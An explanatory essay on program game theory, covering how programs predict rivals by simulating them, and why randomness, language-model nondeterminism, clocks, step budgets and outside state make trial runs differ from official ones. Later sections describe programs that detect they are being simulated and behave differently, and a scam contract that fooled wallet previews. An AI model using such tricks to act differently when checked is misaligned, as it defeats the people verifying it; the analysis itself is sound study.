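The obvious extension to three players is to cooperate with probability ε and otherwise run both opponents. As the post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out, each call then leads to an average of n(1 − ε) further calls, where n is the number of opponents. With one opponent and ε = 0.05, this average is 0.95, so the calls eventually stop. With two opponents, it is 1.9, so the tenth generation of calls alone contains an average of 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, calls.

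The programs may then never halt. Let h be the probability that a call eventually finishes. It finishes if the program cooperates outright, or if both of its runs finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that for ε below 1/2, the halting probability is at most ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05 that is 1/19, so about 95% of official runs would never end. Raising ε to 1/2 or more would make the programs halt, but they would then cooperate at least half the time without running the opponent's program.

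Another solution is for a program to pick one opponent at random and run only that one. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program can punish a defector by defecting, which hurts everyone else equally. It doesn't work when a punishment must target a particular player. The paper gives a game in which player 1 can only take 3 from one of the other two players and give it to the other. If player 1's program runs player 2's and it defects, player 2 may have defected unprovoked or may only be punishing player 3 for defecting, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish.

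Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to control the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. In the version with shared randomness, all programs receive the same random sequence. Each program computes T, the number of entries before the first one below ε.

1. If T is 0, the program acts at once.
2. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on the same sequence with the first entry removed, then with the first two removed, and so on up to the first T.
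3. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and chooses its action in response, for example by cooperating unless someone has defected.

If ε = 0.05 and a program's sequence begins 0.71, 0.34, 0.90, 0.02, the first entry below ε is the fourth, so T is 3. The programs at successive levels of simulation receive the sequence starting from 0.34, 0.90 and 0.02, so their values of T are 2, 1 and 0. Each simulated program has a smaller T than the program that runs it, and a program with T = 0 runs nothing, so the process halts for any number of players. A simulated program can't detect from its sequence that it is in a simulation, because the sequence contains no record of earlier entries.

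Programs that halt can still be too slow to be practical. With three players, the number of calls for one official run grows as 4ᵀ. At ε = 0.05 the average T is 19, and 4¹⁹ is about 275 billion. Nearly all of these calls are repeats, because each shortened sequence has only three different runs. A program that stores and reuses results needs only 57 runs. The paper proves that the expected running time is infinite for small ε without this storage and finite with it.

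These programs run the rival on a shortened random sequence, not the one it will use in the official run. They therefore learn how it acts at earlier stages of an imagined repeated game. That is enough to reward or punish the rival, but those actions may differ from the one it is about to play, which the reader's trial run was meant to find.

### What simulation can enforce

How much cooperation these programs can sustain depends on whether they share their randomness. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves a *folk theorem*, a result describing which payoffs an equilibrium can support, for programs that share a random sequence. For any set of average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, some equilibrium of these programs achieves it when ε is small enough, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold them to.

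Without shared randomness this is no longer true. In the paper's counterexample, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, though at most two can do so, and the rest get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, so with shared randomness the threat of lawyers is enough to sustain 10 each.

Now suppose that each program has its own random sequence, and that pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. It bases this decision on a number far enough along its sequence that the shortening never removes it. When the other two programs simulate pirate 1, the simulation defects with probability at most 3/4. They draw their own numbers for that simulation, so whether they punish is independent of whether pirate 1 defects in the official run. They therefore sometimes hire lawyers when pirate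 1 has cooperated and sometimes fail to punish a defection. Whichever punishment they use, pirate 1 earns at least 10.65 on average, so cooperation is not an equilibrium.

A better program design would not help the pirates, because the paper extends the result to all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, as long as no program can punish an opponent by refusing to halt. Tennenholtz's programs, which compare source text, can support such outcomes without shared randomness, so only running an opponent's code is strictly weaker here than comparing source text.

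Without shared randomness, the folk theorem still holds in one class of games, those in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, but it covers only payoffs that players can reach by acting independently. The game in which player 1 moves 3 from one player to another belongs to this class. In that game, the programs run both opponents at every earlier stage, so player 1 can find out who defected first, and full cooperation is an equilibrium for ε below 1/6.

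### Proof search as an alternative

DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will, and it can reach a conclusion even when running the opponent would never return. Barasz and colleagues study the same rule without a limit on proof length and call the program FairBot. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, both programs find a proof and cooperate, without a regress, even though each is trying to prove something about the other's search. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

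The proof uses Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs. It states that any such system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. If P has a proof, FairBot's search finds it and FairBot cooperates, which makes P true.
2. The system can verify step 1 from FairBot's code, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
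3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and FairBot cooperates.

A program that searches forever can't be submitted, so the proof search needs a length limit. Duclaux and colleagues report that Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed two copies of DupocBot still cooperate if the limit is large enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell also proposed a program that looks for a proof of a weaker statement, "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It is easier to see why this program succeeds against a copy of itself, because both halves of the statement then describe the same thing.

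Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent for two such programs, and which one they reach depends on what they search for. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld points out that the argument would work equally well with the two actions swapped. Two programs that defect if they find a proof of defection, and otherwise cooperate, would defect against each other.

The diagonal argument also applies to programs that search for proofs about each other. In matching pennies, suppose the matcher's program shows heads if there is a proof that the mismatcher's program will show heads, and tails otherwise. The mismatcher's program shows tails if there is a proof that the matcher's program will show heads, and heads otherwise. Proofs can be any length, and the system proves only true statements. If there were a proof that the mismatcher's program shows heads, the matcher's program would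 show heads, and this would be provable. The mismatcher's program would then show tails, contradicting the proof. So no such proof exists, and the matcher's program shows tails. Since the system can't prove the false statement that the matcher's program shows heads, the mismatcher's program shows heads and wins. The matcher's program loses because the system can't prove that its opponent shows heads, although this is true.

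Unlike the ε-grounded bot, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. But to cooperate, FairBot must find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, which may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. Filan suggests treating the proof results as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, though he isn't sure that Löb's theorem applies to such agents.

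The two approaches also work together. The three-line reader's trial run of DupocBot halts, because DupocBot searches through a limited number of proofs and never runs the reader. With a large enough limit, DupocBot finds a proof that the reader will cooperate, using Löb's theorem in the same way, and plays C. The trial run returns this C, and the reader copies it. A finished simulation is itself a computational proof, as Duclaux and colleagues put it, so each program has proved what the other does, DupocBot by reasoning about the reader's code and the reader by executing DupocBot's.

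## Randomness: one run is one draw

A finished trial run proves what the rival does with the random bits that it drew in that run. In the official run it draws new ones. Here is a rival that ignores its opponent and cooperates 80% of the time:

```
play('C' if random() < 0.8 else 'D')
```

Suppose the trial run draws 0.31 and returns C. The official run might draw 0.93, and then the rival defects. The reader passed the right text and the run halted, so premises 2 and 3 hold. Premise 4 fails because the rival's action depends on r, which differs between the two runs.

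### The action, the probabilities and a sample

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of simulating a randomising program. *Pure-strategy simulation* reveals the action the program will draw, while *mixed-strategy simulation* reveals only the probability of each action. In the paper's example, a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. A player with pure-strategy simulation wins every game, but a player with mixed-strategy simulation learns only these probabilities, which don't help it win.

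A trial run with its own random bits returns one sample from the opponent's mixed strategy. The official run may produce a different action, and the sample doesn't show how likely either action was.

We can measure how much the difference affects payoffs in the earlier coordination game, where each player gets 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B. Suppose the rival plays A with probability 0.8.

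| What the reader learns | What the reader plays | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The action the rival will draw | The same action | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 |
| The rival's mixed strategy | Always A | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| One independent sample | The sampled action | 0.64 × 2 + 0.04 × 1 = 1.32 |

None of this applies if a player randomizes before submitting. For example, a player might roll a die and then submit a program that always plays rock. That program is self-contained, so one trial run shows that it will play rock.

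### How often the two runs agree

Let the rival cooperate with probability q, independently in each run. Both runs return C with probability q², and both return D with probability (1 − q)². The chance that they agree is therefore

q² + (1 − q)².

At q = 0.8, the trial run and the actual run agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A reader that predicts whatever the trial run returned is therefore right 68% of the time, while one that always predicts C, without running anything, is right 80% of the time. Agreement is lowest at q = 1/2, where the trial run predicts no better than a coin flip. It rises to 0.905 at q = 0.95 and to about 0.98 at q = 0.99.

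So a trial run predicts well if the rival is nearly deterministic, but a single run can't show that it is. If the reader starts out thinking every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely, one C raises the probability of C in the next run only from 1/2 to 2/3.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare action

More runs give a better picture of the mixed strategy. If the rival plays some action with probability d, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95% confidence, the reader needs (1 − d)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which means

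n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d).

For d = 0.1 the right-hand side is 28.4, so the reader needs 29 runs. For d = 0.01 it is 298.1, so the reader needs 299. For small d the required number of runs is close to 3/d.

These runs estimate the probabilities but don't reveal the next draw. Even a reader that knew q = 0.8 exactly would predict the official action correctly at most 80% of the time.

Repeated runs can also bring back the regress. Suppose a reader runs its rival 29 times before acting, and the rival is an ε-grounded bot with ε = 0.05. Each run of the bot starts the reader again with probability 0.95, and that copy of the reader starts 29 more runs. Each run of the bot therefore leads to 27.55 more on average, so the reader almost never finishes. An author can avoid this by doing the 29 runs by hand, on a draft that doesn't run any programs.

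### The trust game when Alice can predict the exact action

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues work out how much the two kinds of simulation are worth in a trust game. Bob's robot offers Alice an investment. If she lends it $100,000, it makes a profit of $40,000, and Bob can either share the profit equally with her or keep her money. Alice can refuse the offer by walking out. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

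| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob's robot gains by defecting whenever Alice trusts it, so in every Nash equilibrium she walks out and both players earn 0.

Now suppose Alice can pay 2 to learn exactly what the robot will do. Both players would do well if she always simulated and Bob always sent a cooperative robot, with Alice getting 18 and Bob 20. But if the robot always cooperates, Alice can save the 2 by trusting it without simulating, and Bob then earns more with a robot that defects.

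The players can settle on a mixture instead. Suppose Bob sends a defecting robot with probability d.

- If Alice trusts blindly, she earns 20(1 − d) − 100d = 20 − 120d on average.
- If she simulates, she trusts only the cooperative robot and earns 20(1 − d) − 2 = 18 − 20d.

She is willing to mix the two when these are equal, at d = 0.02. Bob earns 20 from a cooperative robot whether or not Alice simulates, and a defecting robot earns him 100 whenever she trusts blindly. He is willing to mix when she does so with probability 1/5. In this equilibrium, Alice simulates four times out of five and earns 17.6 on average, and Bob earns 20. (Bob always defecting and Alice always walking out is still an equilibrium too.)

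Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, had found the same pattern in a version with different payoffs and a simulation cost of 7, where Bob defects with probability 7/100 and Alice simulates with probability 5/6. They also prove that lowering the cost of simulation typically leaves the simulating player's strategy unchanged. In the game above, if the cost fell from 2 to 1, Alice would still simulate four times out of five, and Bob would defect half as often.

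### Why trust collapses when she learns only the probabilities

Suppose next that the robot can use random bits that Alice cannot predict, so that paying 2 tells her only its probability of cooperating, q. If she then trusts it, she earns

20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100

on average, before the cost of simulating.

1. Bob considers a robot that always cooperates. He notices that one with q = 0.99 would still give Alice 18.8, so she would trust it as well, and he would earn more.
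2. The same reasoning takes him down to q = 102/120 = 0.85, where Alice earns exactly the 2 that she spent on simulating.
3. He can go further, because by the time Alice decides whether to trust the robot, she has already spent the 2. She trusts it as long as 120q − 100 is at least 0. The lowest cooperation rate that still earns her trust is therefore 100/120, or about 83.3%.
4. At this rate Bob earns 33.3 from a trusting Alice instead of 20. Whether she simulates, trusts blindly or walks out, he never does worse than with a more cooperative robot.
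5. Alice now earns 0 by trusting the robot, so simulating first leaves her with −2. If Bob sometimes sends a worse robot, she simulates, walks out and again ends up with −2.

Alice therefore never simulates. That leaves the original game, in which she walks out.

Alice learns less from one trial run with fresh random bits than she would from knowing q, the probability that the robot returns C. If she commits to running the robot once and trusting it only when it returns C, she trusts it with probability q, and Bob earns q(100 − 80q) on average. His best choice is q = 0.625, which gives him an average of 31.25. Alice then loses about 15.6 on average, before the cost of the run.

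Several runs can work better if Alice can commit to a strict rule. Suppose she runs the robot four times and trusts it only if all four runs return C. Bob then earns q⁴(100 − 80q), which increases all the way to q = 1, so his best robot always cooperates. This differs from the collapse above because Alice's rule makes her walk out after a single D, even if q is 0.99 and trusting would be better for her. In both simulation papers, the simulating player always plays a best reply to the simulation's result, which rules out such threats. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that this assumption limits how widely their results apply. The assumption is more realistic for a person who decides after seeing the result than for a submitted program, whose rule can no longer change.

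### Where knowing the probabilities still helps

The collapse extends to the large class of games in which the simulated player sees the other's action before responding. Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation adds no equilibrium to these games that is better for both players than every original one, assuming the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both. The trust game belongs to this class because Bob's choice matters only after Alice has trusted him.

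The proof generalises what Bob does to Alice. A player who responds to each action separately can give Alice a low payoff after every action except one, which makes that action more attractive than the others. He can then lower her payoff from it to what she could have guaranteed herself anyway, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players. They therefore look for particular kinds of game in which it does.

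**Partial trust.** Alice gets a third option, such as registering her business where banking is safer but taxes are higher. It pays 10 to each player if the robot cooperates, and −25 to Alice and 25 to Bob if it defects. The robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. After a simulation, Alice prefers full trust only if

120q − 100 ≥ 10q − 25(1 − q),

which requires q to be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. Below that rate she switches to partial trust and Bob's average payoff drops from 29.4 to about 11.8. He therefore stops at 88.2%, where full trust still earns Alice 5.9.

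With a simulation cost of 2, the equilibrium is again a mixture. Bob sends the 88.2% robot with probability 0.92 and one that always defects with probability 0.08. Alice simulates with probability 9/29, or about 31%, and otherwise chooses partial trust. On average, she earns 3.4 and he earns 17.2, while both would earn 0 without simulation.

In games that combine trust with coordination, the players first choose among several trust games and do badly if they choose different ones. Both stay out if simulation is unavailable, but a simulation can show Alice which game Bob's robot will choose. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off when they favour different games and Bob does badly enough if Alice walks out.

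Suppose Bob has to protect his profits with a password. If Alice could predict his random choices (pure-strategy simulation), she could predict the password and steal the money, so he would refuse to deal with her. If she can learn only the probabilities (mixed-strategy simulation), a random password is safe. In some games of this kind, mixed-strategy simulation makes both players better off, but pure-strategy simulation doesn't.

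### When randomness does no harm

A rival can use random numbers and still satisfy premise 4 in three ways.

**Both runs get the same seed.** A *seed* is the starting value from which a generator computes its whole sequence of seemingly random numbers. If the referee gives both programs the seed that the rival will use, the reader can pass it to the rival's program in the trial run. The trial run then returns the action that the rival will draw, so the reader is simulating a pure strategy instead of taking a sample.

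The programs with a shared random sequence in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* could do the same if they passed on the whole sequence instead of shortening it, but two such programs would never halt against each other. Each program also has a private random sequence. A program can supply private numbers to the rival it runs, but the official run uses different ones, so the result is again only a sample.

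A rival's author may not want a shared random seed. In matching pennies, for example, playing heads half the time protects a player only if the opponent can't predict each choice.

**The rival computes its seed from the opponent's source.** For example:

```
seed(text)
play('C' if random() < 0.8 else 'D')
```

This rival cooperates with about 80% of opponents, but always makes the same move against the same opponent. It is self-contained, so one run is enough. It is easy to exploit if its author publishes it first, because the other player can write `play('D')` and keep changing a comment until the rival returns C. This takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 drafts on average and earns 5, whereas defecting against a rival that used truly random bits would earn 4.2 on average.

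**Every branch ends in the same action.** A rival might toss a coin to decide which of two checks to run first on the opponent's source, but cooperate only if the source passes both, so the order doesn't affect its action. Two ε-grounded bots playing each other also end in the same action on every branch.

### Rivals that call a language model

A rival program might put its opponent's source code into a prompt, send the prompt to a large language model and play the answer. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* mentions program games whose programs are prompts for language models.

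A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

In practice, setting a language model's temperature to zero often doesn't make its output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave 80 different answers when prompted with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

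All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". If the rival's action depended only on that choice, the agreement formula would give 0.992² + 0.008², or about 98.4%, compared with the 8% for the full text. This suggests that a rival whose model answers with a single word is easier to predict than one whose model reasons at length first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise found nondeterminism especially pronounced in reasoning models, where small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought.

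A commercial model's output can vary a great deal between runs of the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), three models each wrote 120 exercise plans at that setting, 20 for each of six patients. GPT-4.1 produced 120 different plans, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33.

Some newer models don't offer temperature zero, so a rival program that calls one has randomness built in. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that the GPT-5 series of reasoning models doesn't let users set the temperature. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested how reproducibly models analyse data, GPT-5-mini ran only at its default temperature of 1.

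Overall scores can be much steadier than individual answers, because changes in individual answers can cancel out. *ScienceArena* (2026) gave three models the 2026 physics and chemistry olympiad exams three times each through their ordinary public interfaces. GPT-5.5 got the same physics total every time, and the largest spread, for Claude Opus 4.7 in chemistry, was 4.95 points out of 60. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that, on school mathematics problems, a change in how the server processed a request made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. A rival's action is a single answer, so it can change even when overall scores are steady.

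### Why temperature zero still varies

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch. The routines that do the arithmetic on its graphics processors, called *kernels*, split up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. With one request, a kernel might compute (a + b) + (c + d), and with four requests it might add a, b, c and d in order. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what others send, so the effect looks random to someone sending a single prompt.

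The differences are tiny and matter only when the model's choice is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several processors and models, and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. A rival is therefore most likely to give different answers in the two runs when its model is nearly undecided between C and D.

Like batching, caching can make repeated runs differ. Servers store intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* measured the effect of this cache over 80 episodes in which a model used software tools over several turns, with one request at a time, temperature zero and a fixed seed. Repeated runs matched in every token with the cache off, but with it on, the course of events differed in 37.4% of episodes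 for one model at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were reduced to four bits.

This is a problem for a reader because the trial run can change the state of the server. It leaves the prompt in the cache, and the official run may then reuse stored results that the trial run computed from scratch. When the researchers restored the same cache state before each run, the outputs matched again.

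### What deterministic inference achieves and costs

A fixed seed makes the random choice of tokens repeatable but, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, doesn't remove the variation from arithmetic and batching. Thinking Machines Lab removed that variation by writing *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

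The deterministic software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on the same idea for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models.

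One request that requires determinism can slow down all the others on the server. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one deterministic request among 11 forced the whole batch through slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes generating tokens the fast way and then checking them with a deterministic method.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast kernels and controls the batch size instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches of constant size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It also ties the random numbers to the request, so a prompt with a given seed gets the same answer even above temperature zero. In a test of 32 prompts on each of three large models, every prompt produced the same tokens whether it ran alone or with 31 others, though the answers were at most eight tokens long.

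CoRun produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels, which produced up to 74% less output than the standard software. It works best on a busy server. With a single request and more than 64 places to fill, it was slower than the batch-invariant kernels.

With such a system, a reader can rely on its trial run of a language-model rival if the trial and official runs use the same prompt, seed and model on the same setup. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that results carry over to different hardware, kernel versions or number formats. If the reader and the referee run the rival's model on different types of graphics processor, the rival may still play C in the trial run and D in the official one.

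## Clocks, computing budgets and outside state

A rival that uses no random numbers can still act differently in the trial run and the official run, because its action may depend on its time and computing budget (t) or on outside state (e).

### Reading the clock, waiting and giving up

The simplest way for time to affect a program is that the program reads the clock and branches on it:

```
play('C' if hour() < 12 else 'D')
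```

If an opponent's program plays C before noon and D from noon until midnight, a trial run at 11:59 a.m. returns C, but an official run two minutes later returns D. The trial run predicts the official move correctly unless noon or midnight falls between the two runs, which is rare if they are close together. If the program instead checked whether the current microsecond was even, the trial run would be correct about half the time.

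A program can also wait before it answers. Suppose a rival sleeps for nine seconds, as one tournament entry did, and then cooperates. Premise 4 holds because the rival's action doesn't depend on the time, but premise 3 fails if the reader has to commit before the trial run ends.

A program can stop its analysis when a time limit expires. Like the three-line reader, BudgetBot, from *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, runs its opponent on BudgetBot's source code and copies the result, but it defects if the run takes more than one second. The limit is an ordinary precaution against opponents that never halt.

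The machine's speed can still change BudgetBot's action. Suppose an author's draft spends 0.9 seconds analysing its opponent and then cooperates. BudgetBot runs the draft, gets C in time and cooperates. On a machine that takes 20% longer, the same analysis needs 1.08 seconds, which exceeds BudgetBot's time limit, so BudgetBot stops it and defects. An author who tests the draft on the faster machine sees BudgetBot cooperate and submits the draft. If the referee uses the slower machine, the author earns 0, even though neither program was written to deceive the other.

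The post uses BudgetBot to show how a program can pass NiceProbeInspector's inspection and still defect. The inspection replaces BudgetBot's simulation with C, which leaves BudgetBot nothing slow to run. Its time limit therefore cannot expire, and NiceProbeInspector cooperates. In the game, BudgetBot has to run NiceProbeInspector's whole analysis, and it defects if that takes more than a second.

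BudgetBot can also time out against the ε-grounded bot. Suppose ε = 0.05 and each call takes 20 milliseconds to start. The two programs call each other in turn, so in one second BudgetBot's official run leads to 50 further calls, 25 of them to the ε-grounded bot. The chance that none of those 25 cooperates outright is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, in which case BudgetBot defects. On a machine twice as fast, the ε-grounded bot is called 50 times, and the probability of defection falls to about 8%. Even many trial runs would therefore estimate the wrong mixed strategy if they ran at a different speed from the official run.

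### Ten seconds for each program

Suppose the referee gives each program 10 seconds, including any time it spends running its opponent. If one run of the opponent takes 9 seconds, the program has 1 second left for everything else. It can't run the opponent again to check for randomness or to see how the opponent treats DefectBot. The 29 runs needed to detect a 10% chance of defection would take 261 seconds.

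If a program takes almost the full 10 seconds to run, an opponent with the same limit can't finish a trial run of it, because the opponent has already used some of its own time when the trial starts. The slow program gains little from this if the opponent defects whenever the trial run gives no answer. A program designed to cooperate with such opponents should answer quickly.

Differences between machines matter most near the limit. If the rival computes for 9 seconds in the official run, a slowdown of just over 11% pushes the trial run past the 10-second limit. If the reader stops the trial run at 9.5 seconds to leave itself time to act, a slowdown of 6% is enough. The reader would then be wrong to treat the missing answer as defection, because the official run finishes and the rival may cooperate.

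A copying reader loses more from the opposite error. If the rival returns C after 9 seconds in the trial run, but its official run on a busier machine passes 10 seconds, the rival gets the default action, defection. The reader has copied the C and earns 0. This is less likely with a rival that sleeps for 9 seconds than with one that computes for 9 seconds, because a sleep lasts about equally long on every machine.

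### Counting steps instead of seconds

A limit on computing steps does not depend on machine speed. A comment below the BudgetBot post proposes giving each program an allowance of steps, called *gas*. A program that runs its opponent gives the opponent part of its own gas, and the opponent can pass on part of that to any program it runs. Ethereum, a public ledger that runs small programs called *smart contracts*, uses gas to limit computation. According to *PhishingHook* (2025), execution halts when the gas runs out.

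Suppose each program starts with 1,000 steps, keeps 100 for its own work and passes the rest to the opponent it runs. When two copying programs meet, successive calls receive 1,000, 900, 800 steps and so on, until the tenth call receives 100 and has none left to run its opponent. If the programs' rule is to cooperate in that situation, the tenth call returns C and the nine earlier calls copy it, so the regress ends without random numbers.

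One-second timers wouldn't achieve this. When two copies of BudgetBot run each other, every call starts its own timer, and the outermost timer expires first because it started first. The outermost BudgetBot then defects before any inner call has answered. With gas, the innermost call runs out first, and every call above it still has 100 steps left to use the answer.

The rule needs a second part. A program should cooperate when its own computing allowance is too small to run the opponent, but defect when the opponent uses up the computation it was given without answering. Otherwise an opponent could get it to cooperate by running a pointless loop and then defecting.

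Nested allowances also give the rival a new way to tell the two runs apart. The official run of the rival starts with 1,000 steps, but a reader limited to 1,000 steps can give the trial run at most 900. A rival could defect when it has 1,000 steps and cooperate when it has fewer, so the trial run would return C and the official run D. Hiding the remaining allowance from programs doesn't prevent this, because the rival can start an 850-step loop as a nested run and see whether it finishes. The loop will finish in the official run, where a nested run can have 900 steps, but not in the trial run, where it can have only 800. An author who tests a draft by hand can remove the difference by giving the rival the full 1,000 steps.

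Counting a program's steps consistently is difficult on ordinary hardware. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) needed a count that would be the same every time a program ran. In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, they report that no known x86 processor counted completed instructions reliably enough, partly because an instruction interrupted by a memory fault restarts and is counted twice. The only suitable counter on modern Intel processors counted completed conditional branches. A referee that interprets the programs in software can avoid the problem by counting the steps itself.

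### Outside state

A program's action can also depend on files, replies from a network, or a stored history of earlier games. Here is a rival that keeps a counter in a file:

```
n = read('count')
write('count', n + 1)
play('C' if n % 2 == 0 else 'D')
```

If the counter starts at 0, the trial run returns C and leaves the counter at 1. The official run then reads the 1 and plays D. This rival uses neither randomness nor the clock, yet a single trial run always gives the wrong answer because it changes the counter.

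More often, something else changes the state between the two runs. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. Here, the check is the trial run and the use is the official run. A rival that cooperates only if a certain web page contains the word "peace" may cooperate in the trial run and then defect in the official run because someone has edited the page.

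### Previewing a transaction

Ethereum users face this problem with real money. A transaction calls a smart contract, for example to exchange one currency for another, and the result depends on the state of the ledger when the transaction executes. Many *wallets*, the programs used to sign transactions, first simulate the transaction and show the expected result. Like a trial run, the simulation executes the real code on the real input, but earlier.

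Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a fraudulent website that offered a user a small payment. The wallet's simulation at first correctly predicted that the user would receive it, but the site's operators then changed the contract's stored state. The user signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction emptied the wallet. SC Media's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* puts the loss at 143.45 Ether, or about $460,000.

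How much would a user have to check to rule this out? Ivanov, Yan and Kompalli (2023), in *TxT*, worked out conditions under which a tested transaction must follow the same path when it executes for real. They went through Ethereum's 145 basic instructions and found eight that read values which can change independently of earlier transactions to the contract. These include the time and number of the current block (the batch of transactions being added to the ledger), the price offered for gas, and the balance of an account that isn't party to the transaction. Their guarantee applies if two conditions hold:

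- The same transaction runs the same code in both runs, without using any of the eight instructions.
- Nobody else has sent a transaction to the same contract since the test.

The first condition concerns what a contract accesses, whether or not its result depends on it, so a contract that reads the time and ignores it fails. Even so, Ivanov and colleagues found that their tool could test 96.5% of more than 1.3 billion past transactions.

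The second condition looks too weak as they define it, because it counts only transactions sent directly to the contract. A transaction sent to a different contract can call this one and change its stored data, so a tester would have to watch for those too. They also leave the question of reordering transactions for profit to future work.

A last-minute check cannot rule out reordering. A simulator runs one transaction on the current state, but another transaction may enter the same block ahead of it and change that state. *WalletProbe* (2025) examined ten wallet extensions that simulate transactions and found that reordering could make the preview wrong in all ten. It calls this an inherent limitation of simulators.

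A contract can also behave differently because it detects the simulation. Simulators have to fill in some values they can't know in advance, and two of the ten wallets used predictable defaults. Among contracts deployed between January and November 2024, *WalletProbe* found 26 that made transfers or called other contracts depending on such values. After hearing of the problem, both wallets stopped showing previews for transactions that depend on these values. The preview had returned the contract's action for one value of an extra input, and the contract's author had chosen a different action for the value in the official run.

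### Giving both runs the same time and state

The remedies either make t and e the same in both runs or prevent the rival from reading them. Most need the referee's help, because the reader controls only the trial run.

With a frozen snapshot, the referee saves a copy of all the files and other state that programs may read, and starts every run from that copy. The counter rival then reads 0 and plays C in both runs. If only the reader uses a snapshot, the trial run can't change the real files, but someone else still can before the official run. A snapshot also can't contain a reply that a web server has yet to send, so the referee has to block network access or store the replies in advance.

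**A supplied clock.** The referee can give every program the same starting time and advance the clock according to the program's progress. *SchedCheck* (2026), a tool for testing event-driven programs, advances the clock by one tick per simulated step, so the work done in a tick depends on the program and not on the computer's speed. *Operator, can you hear me?* (2026) describes an emulator for mobile-phone firmware that derives time from the number of instructions executed. The emulator forbids waiting on the real clock because that would make results depend on how the host computer schedules its work.

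*RSLCPP* (2026) tested such control in ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. With the paper's deterministic framework, a test system gave identical results in all 600 runs, 100 on each of six processors. In a separate test that estimated a vehicle's motion from laser scans, the ordinary software gave repeatable results on one processor but noticeably varying results on two others. Testing only on the first processor might have suggested that the program was deterministic.

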